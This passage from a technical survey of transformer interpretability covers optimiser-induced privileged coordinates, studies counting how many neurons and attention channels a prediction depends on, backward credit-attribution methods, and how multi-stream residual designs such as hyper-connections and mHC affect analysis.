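Elhage and colleagues did not establish conclusively that Adam was the cause. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this directly in a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. A few coordinates stood out when the model was trained with Adam, but none did with stochastic gradient descent. Caples, who co-wrote the post, explains that gradient descent allows features to line up with coordinates, but they are very unlikely to do so by chance. Caples expects that a model trained first with Adam and then with gradient descent would keep its special coordinates. McClendon and colleagues cite a larger model, with 1.4 billion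 parameters, that developed none of the usual outliers when trained on a trillion tokens with an optimiser chosen to avoid them.

Which coordinates develop massive activations depends largely on chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed. The three largest coordinates at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first version, they were already the top three after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. A coordinate number therefore identifies a massive activation only within one trained model, not across models with the same architecture and training data.

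## Counting the components behind one prediction

Splitting GPT-2 small's MLPs into neurons gives a sum of about 37,000 terms, and most of them raise or lower any given logit at least slightly. Oskin (2026, *Through the Looking Glass*) tried to count how many such terms one prediction depends on. For a model of this size, the answer ranges from 8 to almost 24,000, depending on how "depends on" is defined.

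Oskin trained the model from scratch and also split its attention heads into smaller components. A head's output matrix has 64 columns, and the head writes a weighted sum of them. Each column counts as one component, called a channel. Like a neuron, a channel can only write a multiple of one fixed vector. The model has 46,080 components in all, made up of 36,864 neurons and 9,216 channels. The main measurements cover 115 predictions that the model gave a probability of at least 30%. More confident predictions generally involved fewer components.

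### Three ways to count

The contributions to a logit can be positive or negative, and they largely cancel. Suppose 41 components contribute to a logit (the numbers are invented). One adds 5, another adds 4, twenty add 1 each and nineteen subtract 1 each. How many components make up 90% of the total depends on which total we use. If $\kappa_c$ is the contribution of component $c$, there are three candidates:

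| Total | Formula | Value | Components needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | $\sum_c \kappa_c$ | 10 | 2 |
| Positive only | $\sum_c \max(\kappa_c, 0)$ | 29 | 20 |
| Absolute | $\sum_c \lvert \kappa_c \rvert$ | 48 | 37 |

In Oskin's model, the median counts were 53 for the net total, 11,974 for the positive total and 23,971 for the absolute total. The negative contributions added up to about 20 times the net total, compared with a median of seven times across all 18 models in the study. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% increased the net count by at most a quarter in the models tested.

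The net count is low partly because negative contributions cancel most of the positive ones. If the negative contributions total 20 times the net, the positive ones total 21 times the net, so the top 53 components supply only about 4% of the positive total. Other groups of positive components could reach the same sum, just as any nine of the small ones add up to 9 in the example. The ranking finds the smallest such group, but only an intervention can show whether the model depends on it more than on the others.

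The count also depends on what is treated as one component. Treating each head as one reduces the count from 53 to 24. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a head or neuron does not always correspond to a single computation.

### Removing the top components

Oskin next removed the highest-ranked components at the position of the prediction and let the change carry through the rest of the model. Removing the top 32 changed about half of the predictions, and removing the top 128 changed nearly all of them. Removing the same number of random components changed at most 5%.

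The logit fell by only 42–50% of the sum of the removed contributions. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair. The final normalisation may also explain some of it, because these figures use the raw logit, which rises when the normalisation scale shrinks.

To reduce such distortions, Oskin measures damage by the margin, the predicted token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The choice of measure makes little difference in this model, but in the original GPT-2 small, the raw logit and the margin typically gave opposite results in 39% of cases on whether a removal had helped or harmed the prediction.

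To find how few removals are enough, Oskin removed the top component, then the top two, and so on until the prediction changed. The median was 13 components. The removed components are necessary as a group, but the model may not need each of them, and a different selection might change the prediction with fewer removals. The median also leaves out the 27% of predictions that didn't change under any removal from the list. On 11–28% of predictions in the four models checked, a larger removal restored an answer that a smaller one had changed, so a search that assumes damage grows steadily can give the wrong number.

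### Keeping a few components and removing the rest

The opposite test asks which components are enough to produce the prediction. Oskin searched for such sets in three steps:

1. Keep the components from the removal test and set every other neuron and channel at that position to zero. The kept components recompute their outputs from what is left in the stream.
2. If the model no longer predicts the same token, find the kept component that has lost the most of its contribution, and restore the earlier components that normally drive it. Repeat until the token returns.
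3. Drop every component that the set can do without.

The median set had eight components, or 0.017% of the model. In one example, the model continued "When everything is going well then you just" with "have". The search found a set of 18 components, seven of them attention channels. Removing just one of these, a channel in layer 1, from the intact model changed the answer. The word "have" isn't among the top 999 tokens that this channel promotes, but the channel feeds a neuron in layer 10, which feeds a neuron in layer 11 that promotes "have" above every other token.

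Setting almost everything to zero also removes the support for rival tokens, so the right token could score highest even if the remaining components did little to support it. Oskin checked for this by keeping no components. On 12% of predictions, the input token's embedding alone gave the same answer, as one would expect for pairs like "Barack" and "Obama", and the study excluded these. Among the 115 predictions for which the search then succeeded, random sets of the same size never produced the token. The same number of components ranked highest by contribution produced it only 7% of the time, so contribution is a poor guide to which components work together as a set.

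The sets also depend on context. When Oskin kept them at positions in other texts where the model normally predicts a different token, only 7% of the sets still produced the original token.

But these sets are not unique. A second search, starting from random components, succeeded almost as often and found sets of the same median size. Their average overlap with the first sets was 0.31, where 0 means no shared components and 1 means identical sets. In a fifth of cases, the two sets shared no components. The model often has several ways to produce the same token, so a list of eight components is just one possible explanation. The search also needs to be given the right token in advance, and it may miss smaller sets.

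Most importantly, the test covers only one position. All components run normally at earlier positions, and the kept attention channels can read their outputs. In the "Mrs. Durs" example, a sufficient set could include channels of the induction head without counting the previous-token head, which still runs many tokens earlier. The model therefore needs many more components to process the text than the eight that are enough at the last position.

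Oskin ran the same tests on 12 models trained by others. The table shows the medians for five of them alongside the model trained for the study:

| Model | Net count | Absolute count | Removals that change the answer | Sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's model | 53 | 23,971 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-2 small | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 6 |
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 14 | 4 |
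| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 9 | 2 |

The sets of two in the largest models cover only the predictions for which the search finished, 47 of 60 in Mistral and 32 of 60 in Qwen. The remaining, harder cases may need larger sets.

### What the other components do

Oskin argues that the remaining components mostly carry information between layers and keep the stream organised. To measure this, the study fitted one matrix per layer that predicts the stream after the layer from the stream before it, whatever the text. It then tested the matrices on new positions. If $\Delta_p$ is what the layer really wrote at position $p$ and $\hat{d}_p$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction that the matrix predicts, the share explained is

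$$s_l = \left(\frac{\sum_p (\Delta_p \cdot \hat{d}_p)^2}{\sum_p \lVert \Delta_p \rVert^2}\right)^{1/2}$$

The median over layers was 74%. Because the formula takes a square root, this is a ratio of lengths, so about three quarters of what a layer writes, measured by length, is a fixed linear function of what it received. Measured by squared length, as variance usually is, the share is about 55%. The formula also depends only on the direction of the predicted vector, not its length.

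A fixed linear map can do more than routine upkeep of the stream. For example, such a map would perfectly describe a layer that always erased half of what it read. When Oskin replaced the components at the position of the prediction with these maps, the maps alone produced the right token in a quarter of cases. For the remaining predictions, the maps provided a more realistic background than zeros for finding sufficient sets. One version of the search needed 18 components with the maps and 16 with zeros, so the sets aren't small merely because zeros empty the stream.

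The other components might also store information for later tokens. Oskin tested this by keeping only the components that make up 90% of the net total, or equally many random ones, and measuring how well the model predicted the tokens that followed. Both versions did about equally well, even 512 tokens later. Oskin concludes that the rest of the model isn't mainly storing information for later tokens. This is weak evidence, because both versions remove more than 99% of the components and would lose any useful information those components stored.

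The negative contributions could come from components that specifically suppress a rival token. Oskin tested this with pairs of positions that had the same last four tokens but different confident predictions, measuring the contributions to each predicted token at the other position, where it lost. Relative to its positive contribution, the losing token received about as much negative contribution as other plausible tokens did. It usually lost because the winner got more support. In the six models tested, the loser had 63–84% of the winner's net contribution. This is compatible with the finding that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small suppresses copying, because that head targets words already in the text, and the pairs were not chosen for repeated words.

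### Passing credit backwards

Direct contributions favour late layers. In Oskin's model, the later half of the layers received about twice as much credit as the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components from each half changed nearly the same share of predictions (32% and 29%). Tracing the inputs of the 53 components, then the inputs of those inputs, and so on, gave a median of 736 components at the same position, or 1.6% of the model. Removing them all changed 98% of predictions, compared with 9% for random sets of the same size.

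Two other methods from 2026 follow the credit across positions too. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, start from each component's DLA. Their method, UNPACK, freezes the attention weights and neuron activations, and then repeats two steps until all credit has reached the token embeddings:

1. Divide a head's credit among the positions it attended to, or an MLP's credit among its neurons, according to how much each contributed in the relevant direction.
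2. Divide each of these shares among the earlier components that wrote what the head or neuron read. For a head, one third goes through the query, one third through the key and one third through the value.

The equal thirds are chosen rather than measured, but they let a previous-token head get credit for changing where an induction head attends, which direct logit attribution (DLA) can't give it.

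Dividing by the net becomes dangerous when a method does it repeatedly. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9, the net is 1, and one unit of credit turns into 10 and −9 units. After another such step, the credit could reach 100. UNPACK therefore sets a minimum size for the denominator:

$$\text{denominator} = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)\,\max\Big(\Big|\sum_i r_i\Big|,\; 0.8 \sum_i |r_i|\Big)$$

where $r_i$ are the contributions. In the example the denominator becomes 15.2, and the shares are about 0.66 and −0.59. This keeps the credit from exploding, but the shares now add up to only 0.07, so most of the net credit disappears. Without the minimum, UNPACK's ranking of input tokens was no better than chance in a test on 15 prompts. Any minimum factor from 0.2 upwards fixed this.

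Chen and colleagues compared UNPACK with the path-patching results for the name circuit in GPT-2 small. Starting from the name movers, they ranked earlier heads by the credit each received through the query. The best-placed S-inhibition head had a median rank of 1 through the query and 10 through the key, which agrees with the original finding that these heads act on the queries. Previous-token heads had a median rank of 3 among the inputs to the induction heads' keys.

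These rankings leave out layer 0, whose heads received high credit on every prompt, even when no name was repeated. Chen and colleagues suggest that those heads act like a constant bias. They could distinguish this effect from task-specific credit only by comparing the prompts with matching ones that had no repeated name. So although UNPACK runs on a single prompt, interpreting its output may require a second one.

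They also compared the strength of connections between components with the damage from cutting them, in Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Within each layer, the average rank correlation was between 0.72 and 0.96. This supports the connection strengths but doesn't test the backward steps, because the strengths come from the forward run alone.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, send a vector backwards instead of dividing up credit. They start with the unembedding vector of the predicted token and update it at each layer:

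$$t_{\text{mid}} = t_{l+1} + g_l^{\text{MLP}}(t_{l+1}), \qquad t_l = t_{\text{mid}} + g_l^{\text{attn}}(t_{\text{mid}})$$

The functions $g$ carry the vector back through a linear approximation of each MLP and attention layer. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the vector at its layer and position. Without the $g$ terms, the vector would never change, and the score would be ordinary DLA apart from the final scale. Like the J-lens, the method includes the responses of later layers, but it does so for one prompt, while the J-lens averages over many.

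Jantsch and colleagues compared their method's scores for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the name task with the results of activation patching. The correlation was 0.80, and the two rankings shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order was largely noise. The method is therefore better at finding the most important heads than at ranking the rest.

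It is also much faster than patching, taking 129 seconds on a set of long question-answering prompts, compared with 5,371. But on a combined test of removing and restoring top-ranked components in the name task, it scored 86.9, while ranking heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9. On factual prompts it scored higher, 123.5 to 92.8. Jantsch and colleagues warn that the method misses suppressive mechanisms such as the negative name movers, because it explains a logit and not the final probability.

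### Ranking components one at a time

Even patching results for every component don't show which ones work as a group. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding an equation that fits a set of numbers. They wanted to know which parts of its encoder, the half that reads the numbers, make the model write an operator such as "sin".

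One of the methods they tested ranks components by how much the logit changes when each one's output is replaced. They call it "direct logit attribution" (DLA), but it is a form of patching that measures total effects. Ordinary DLA couldn't score these encoder components, because the decoder produces the equation and the encoder's outputs aren't terms in the decoder's final sum. Their negative result is therefore not evidence against ordinary DLA.

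van Breda and Acar replaced every encoder component's output with its average and then restored the components one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. For "sin", the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model needed almost all of them to work again. An evolutionary search that tested whole sets found a working circuit of 57 components. The search wasn't always successful either, since only 13 of the 28 circuits it found met all of the study's criteria, and the circuits contained 40–78% of the components. But a search over sets can keep components that are useful only together, which a ranking based on single replacements can miss.

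## Transformers with several residual streams

In an ordinary transformer, a component's output stays in the residual stream at full strength unless a later component cancels it. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu et al., 2024) replaces this fixed rule with learned weights. Each position has several streams, usually four, and the model learns how strongly each layer reads from and writes to each one.

Using several residual streams is meant to avoid a trade-off in earlier designs. When layers normalise the stream before reading it, as in GPT-2, the inputs to neighbouring deep layers become very similar, so each extra layer adds little. Normalising after each addition avoids this but weakens the gradients.

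A model with hyper-connections starts with $n$ copies of the token's embedding. If $x_l$ is a matrix with one stream in each row, the update is

$$x_{l+1} = H^{\text{res}}_l x_l + (H^{\text{post}}_l)^\top F_l(H^{\text{pre}}_l x_l)$$

$F_l$ is an attention layer or an MLP, which count as separate layers here. The $n$ read weights in $H^{\text{pre}}$ combine the streams into one vector of ordinary width. The $n$ write weights in $H^{\text{post}}$ set how much of the layer's output goes to each stream. The $n \times n$ mixing matrix $H^{\text{res}}$ replaces each stream with a combination of all of them. In the better-performing version, all three sets of weights also depend on the current token. After the last layer, the model adds the streams together, then normalises and unembeds the result as usual.

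Using four streams added about 394,000 parameters to a model with 1.2 billion and lowered its loss from 2.811 to 2.781. Learned weights on a single stream didn't lower the loss (2.819).

### Why the mixing matrix is constrained

In December 2025, Zhenda Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek proposed manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that training with the original hyper-connections often became unstable in deep models. Everything in the streams passes through every later mixing matrix, so small effects compound. If each matrix lengthened a vector by 10%, the 86 matrices in DeepSeek-V4-Flash would together make it about 3,600 times as long.

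mHC therefore makes each mixing matrix doubly stochastic, which means that it has no negative entries and that every row and every column sums to one. Such a matrix can't increase the overall length of what it multiplies. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the guarantee holds at any depth. The rows make each new stream a weighted average of the old ones, and the columns keep the total over all streams the same.

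To obtain such a matrix, the model makes all entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. Yang and Gao (2026) point out in *mHC-lite* that a finite number of rounds gives only an approximation, and that the errors can build up through the layers. Their variant builds exact matrices by averaging permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams.

### What happens to the sum

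Substituting the update into itself gives

$$x_L = \left(H^{\text{res}}_{L-1} \cdots H^{\text{res}}_0\right) x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \left(H^{\text{res}}_{L-1} \cdots H^{\text{res}}_{l+1}\right) (H^{\text{post}}_l)^\top y_l$$

where $y_l$ is the output of layer $l$. Each output reaches the end multiplied by all later mixing matrices. If we record these matrices and the write weights during a run and hold them fixed, the contributions still add up exactly. When the model adds its streams at the end, each layer has a single weight:

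$$w_l = \mathbf{1}^\top H^{\text{res}}_{L-1} \cdots H^{\text{res}}_{l+1} (H^{\text{post}}_l)^\top$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. We can therefore still use DLA if we multiply each output by its $w_l$, and we can split the outputs into heads and neurons as before.

In the original design, these weights can remove information without any component writing its negative. Zhu and colleagues unfolded a trained model in this way and found that the embedding contributed to the inputs of most layers but not to the final output.

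Exact mHC rules this out in a model that adds its streams at the end. Every column of the mixing matrices sums to one, so the matrices cancel out of $w_l$, leaving the sum of the layer's write weights. Mixing still moves information between streams, which changes what later layers read.

For example, take two streams that each hold one number, the score of a token. The embedding puts 1 in each stream. Layer 1 outputs 2 and writes it with weights 1.5 and 0.5. Layer 2 outputs 1, writes it only to stream 2, and has the mixing matrix

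$$H^{\text{res}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{bmatrix}$$

| Source | Stream 1 before mixing | Stream 2 before mixing | Stream 1 at the end | Stream 2 at the end | Final sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Layer 2 | | | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |

Layer 1 contributes 4 to the final sum with or without the mixing. But a later layer that read only stream 2 would receive 1.5 from layer 1, instead of 1 without mixing. If the matrix had 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, each column would sum to 1.5, and layer 1's contribution would grow from 4 to 6.

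Removing layer 1 lowers the score by 4 if all the weights stay fixed. In a real run the weights may change, because the model computes them from the streams. If layer 2's write weight for stream 2 rose from 1 to 1.5, the score would fall by only 3.5, even though layer 2's output stayed the same. A researcher who looked for self-repair only in the layers' outputs would miss this change.

Virtual weights also still apply. Mixing combines whole streams without mixing the coordinates within them, so the connection from layer $a$ to layer $b$ is the usual matrix product times a single number that depends on the text. The logit lens can be applied at any depth by adding the streams and unembedding the sum. In exact mHC, this gives the output the model would produce if all later layers wrote nothing.

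### Removing two streams and restoring one

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, warn that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't transfer directly. They trained an mHC model with 781 million parameters and four streams, and tested whether one stream could stand in for another:

1. Run the model normally, and save the streams and mixing matrices.
2. Set two streams to zero at one layer, keep the mixing matrices fixed, and measure how far the predictions move, using KL divergence.
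3. Restore one of the two streams and measure again.

The recovery is the share of the damage that the restored stream undoes:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{KL}(\text{one stream restored})}{D_{KL}(\text{both streams removed})}$$

These are the averages over all layers:

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.40% | 58.69% |
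| 0 and 2 | 80.61% | 74.78% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.14% | 66.45% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.47% | 81.10% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.56% | 82.42% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.80% | 71.51% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant, because restoring either one recovers most of what is lost when both are disrupted. Streams 1 and 3 also have fairly similar contents, but they are not interchangeable, since restoring stream 3 recovers 15.86 percentage points more than restoring stream 1.

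The evidence for redundancy is weaker than the evidence for asymmetry. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If two streams each supplied half of the same signal, restoring either one would halve the change and so undo about 75% of the damage. This calculation is only a rough guide because the changes in this experiment were often large, but it shows that recovery can reach 75% without one stream holding a copy of the other.

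### When one stream takes over

In small models, most of the extra streams may hardly matter. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) studied four-stream models with 120 and 360 million parameters. After the earliest layers, the mixing matrices were close to the identity, so the streams barely mixed. The layers read mostly from one stream and wrote mostly to it, and its vector grew much longer than the others.

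Alimaskina and colleagues also trained crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that represent all the streams with one shared set of features. They assigned each feature to the stream where it was strongest, and from layer 4 onwards most features were assigned to the dominant stream. In such a model, researchers would find most of the features by applying single-stream tools to that stream.

To test whether the mixing mattered, they trained models with the matrix fixed at the identity in all but every sixth layer. Perplexity on the main test set changed from 26.22 to 25.93 in the smaller model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the larger one. On another test set, however, the larger model's perplexity worsened from 50.95 to 55.15.

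The researchers suggest that the collapse begins because all streams start as identical copies. If one gains a small advantage, layers read from it and write to it more, which increases the advantage. Giving each copy slightly different learned scales at the start reduced the imbalance and lowered perplexity to 25.65 and 24.29.

DeepSeek's V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter production model with mHC, doesn't show the same collapse. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured its four streams in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* and found that each layer used about two of them. Streams 0 and 1 dominated most reads in the first half of the model, and streams 2 and 3 did in the second half.

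They then changed the weights without retraining:

| Change | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Keep the three largest read weights for each token | 2.4% |
| Keep the two largest read weights | 12.1% |
| Keep the two largest write weights | 14.0% |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 41.4% |
| Average mixing matrices in layers 0–21 | 0.2% |

Perplexity understates some of the damage. Keeping only two write weights reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, from 95.75% to 58.15%. An analysis limited to the two strongest streams at each layer would therefore leave out part of what the model's accuracy depends on.

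The last row of the table supports the frozen sum. The model needs its early mixing matrices, but they hardly need to vary from token to token. Changes in mixing are therefore unlikely to account for much of the model's response to an ordinary ablation. The experiment didn't replace the read and write weights with averages, so those weights could still change in response to an ablation.

### Streams that never mix

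If the mixing contributes so little, designers can leave it out. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4-preview has four streams and fixes every mixing matrix at the identity. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) explains that Alibaba's Qwen team also dropped the mixing from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter model. In the team's tests on a smaller model, widening the stream with fixed weights lowered the loss from 1.617 to 1.596, full mHC reached 1.594, and the new design reached 1.590.

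Without mixing, each stream is again a plain sum. Stream $c$ before layer $v$ holds

$$R_c^{(v)} = R_c^{(0)} + \sum_{u<v} s_c^{(u)}\, y^{(u)}$$

where $s_c^{(u)}$ is the weight with which layer $u$ wrote its output to stream $c$. Researchers can therefore split whatever a layer reads into exact contributions from earlier layers. However, the model multiplies every coordinate of every stream by its own gate when it reads them. These gates depend on the text, so nobody can fold them into the weights as with a normalisation gain. Rotating the streams would change the model's output, which gives them a privileged basis by design.

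The Qwen team used this split to compare a 20-layer model with four streams to an ordinary one trained the same way. One stream carried information from the first layer over long distances, and the other three mostly linked nearby layers. The first layer's share of the input to the attention layer at depth 15 was 13.8%, up from 2.0% in the ordinary model. These shares are based on the lengths of the contributions, so two large vectors that cancelled each other would both appear important.

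The team also tried letting each layer read only its two most strongly gated streams. This barely affected results during pretraining but clearly reduced quality after the later stages of training, so a stream that seems unused in a base model may matter in the finished model.

Mixing also proved unnecessary in two studies that added streams to pretrained models. In *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) froze the original weights of OLMo-2 1B and trained only the connections. Fixing the mixing at the identity lowered the test loss slightly for every number of streams they tried, for instance from 1.35 to 1.33 with four streams.

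In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) adapted ModernBERT, a text encoder, for document search and divided its residual streams between two objectives. Half the streams fed a score based on matching words, and the other half fed a score based on meaning. With four streams, the model averaged 0.4529 on 13 search benchmarks, compared with 0.4410 for a model in which both objectives used all the streams. The gain was just as large when the streams were not mixed.

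Streams with different objectives diverged only in the last few layers, where their cosine similarity fell to about 0.26. Streams with the same objective stayed nearly identical, with a similarity of about 0.99. The last MLPs read mainly from the word-matching streams and wrote mainly to the meaning streams. Researchers therefore can't infer from a stream's assigned objective which task will use its information, and still have to trace the reads and writes or patch the stream.

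### Choosing among earlier outputs

*Frac-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the ordinary residual stream into parts instead of copying it, which saves memory. If the connection weights stay fixed, the stream can still be written as a sum of the components' contributions, but parts of a single component's output may be weighted differently.

Attention Residuals go further and replace the running sum with a choice among earlier outputs. Layer $l$ receives

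$$\sum_{i<l} \alpha_{i \to l}\, y_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to l} = \underset{i<l}{\text{softmax}}\big(q_l \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(y_i)\big)$$

where $q_l$ is a learned vector. A layer can give an old output almost no weight even if the next layer gives it a lot, so information can disappear from one layer's input and return in another's. *Depth Memory* (2026) contrasts this with hyper-connections, which combine earlier outputs in a few streams without keeping each one separately.

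Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so one version saves memory by first adding up the outputs within blocks of layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses blocks of eight layers, counting attention and MLPs as separate layers. In the Qwen team's comparison, the full version and the team's own design both had a loss of 1.762, the version with blocks of four layers had 1.773, and an ordinary stream had 1.789.

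If the weights $\alpha$ are frozen, each layer's input is again an exact sum, so researchers can apply DLA to the final vector by multiplying each output by its weight. In the block version, all components in a completed block share one weight. The logit lens is harder to justify because no running total passes unchanged from one layer to the next.

The weights are easy to read, but they don't show what the model relies on. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) tested this by masking groups of sources and rescaling the weights of the rest. In an ordinary model fitted with a rule that favours recent layers, the visible weights just reproduced the rule. A model trained with Attention Residuals from the start had three localised patterns with causal effects, but finding them required the masking experiments.
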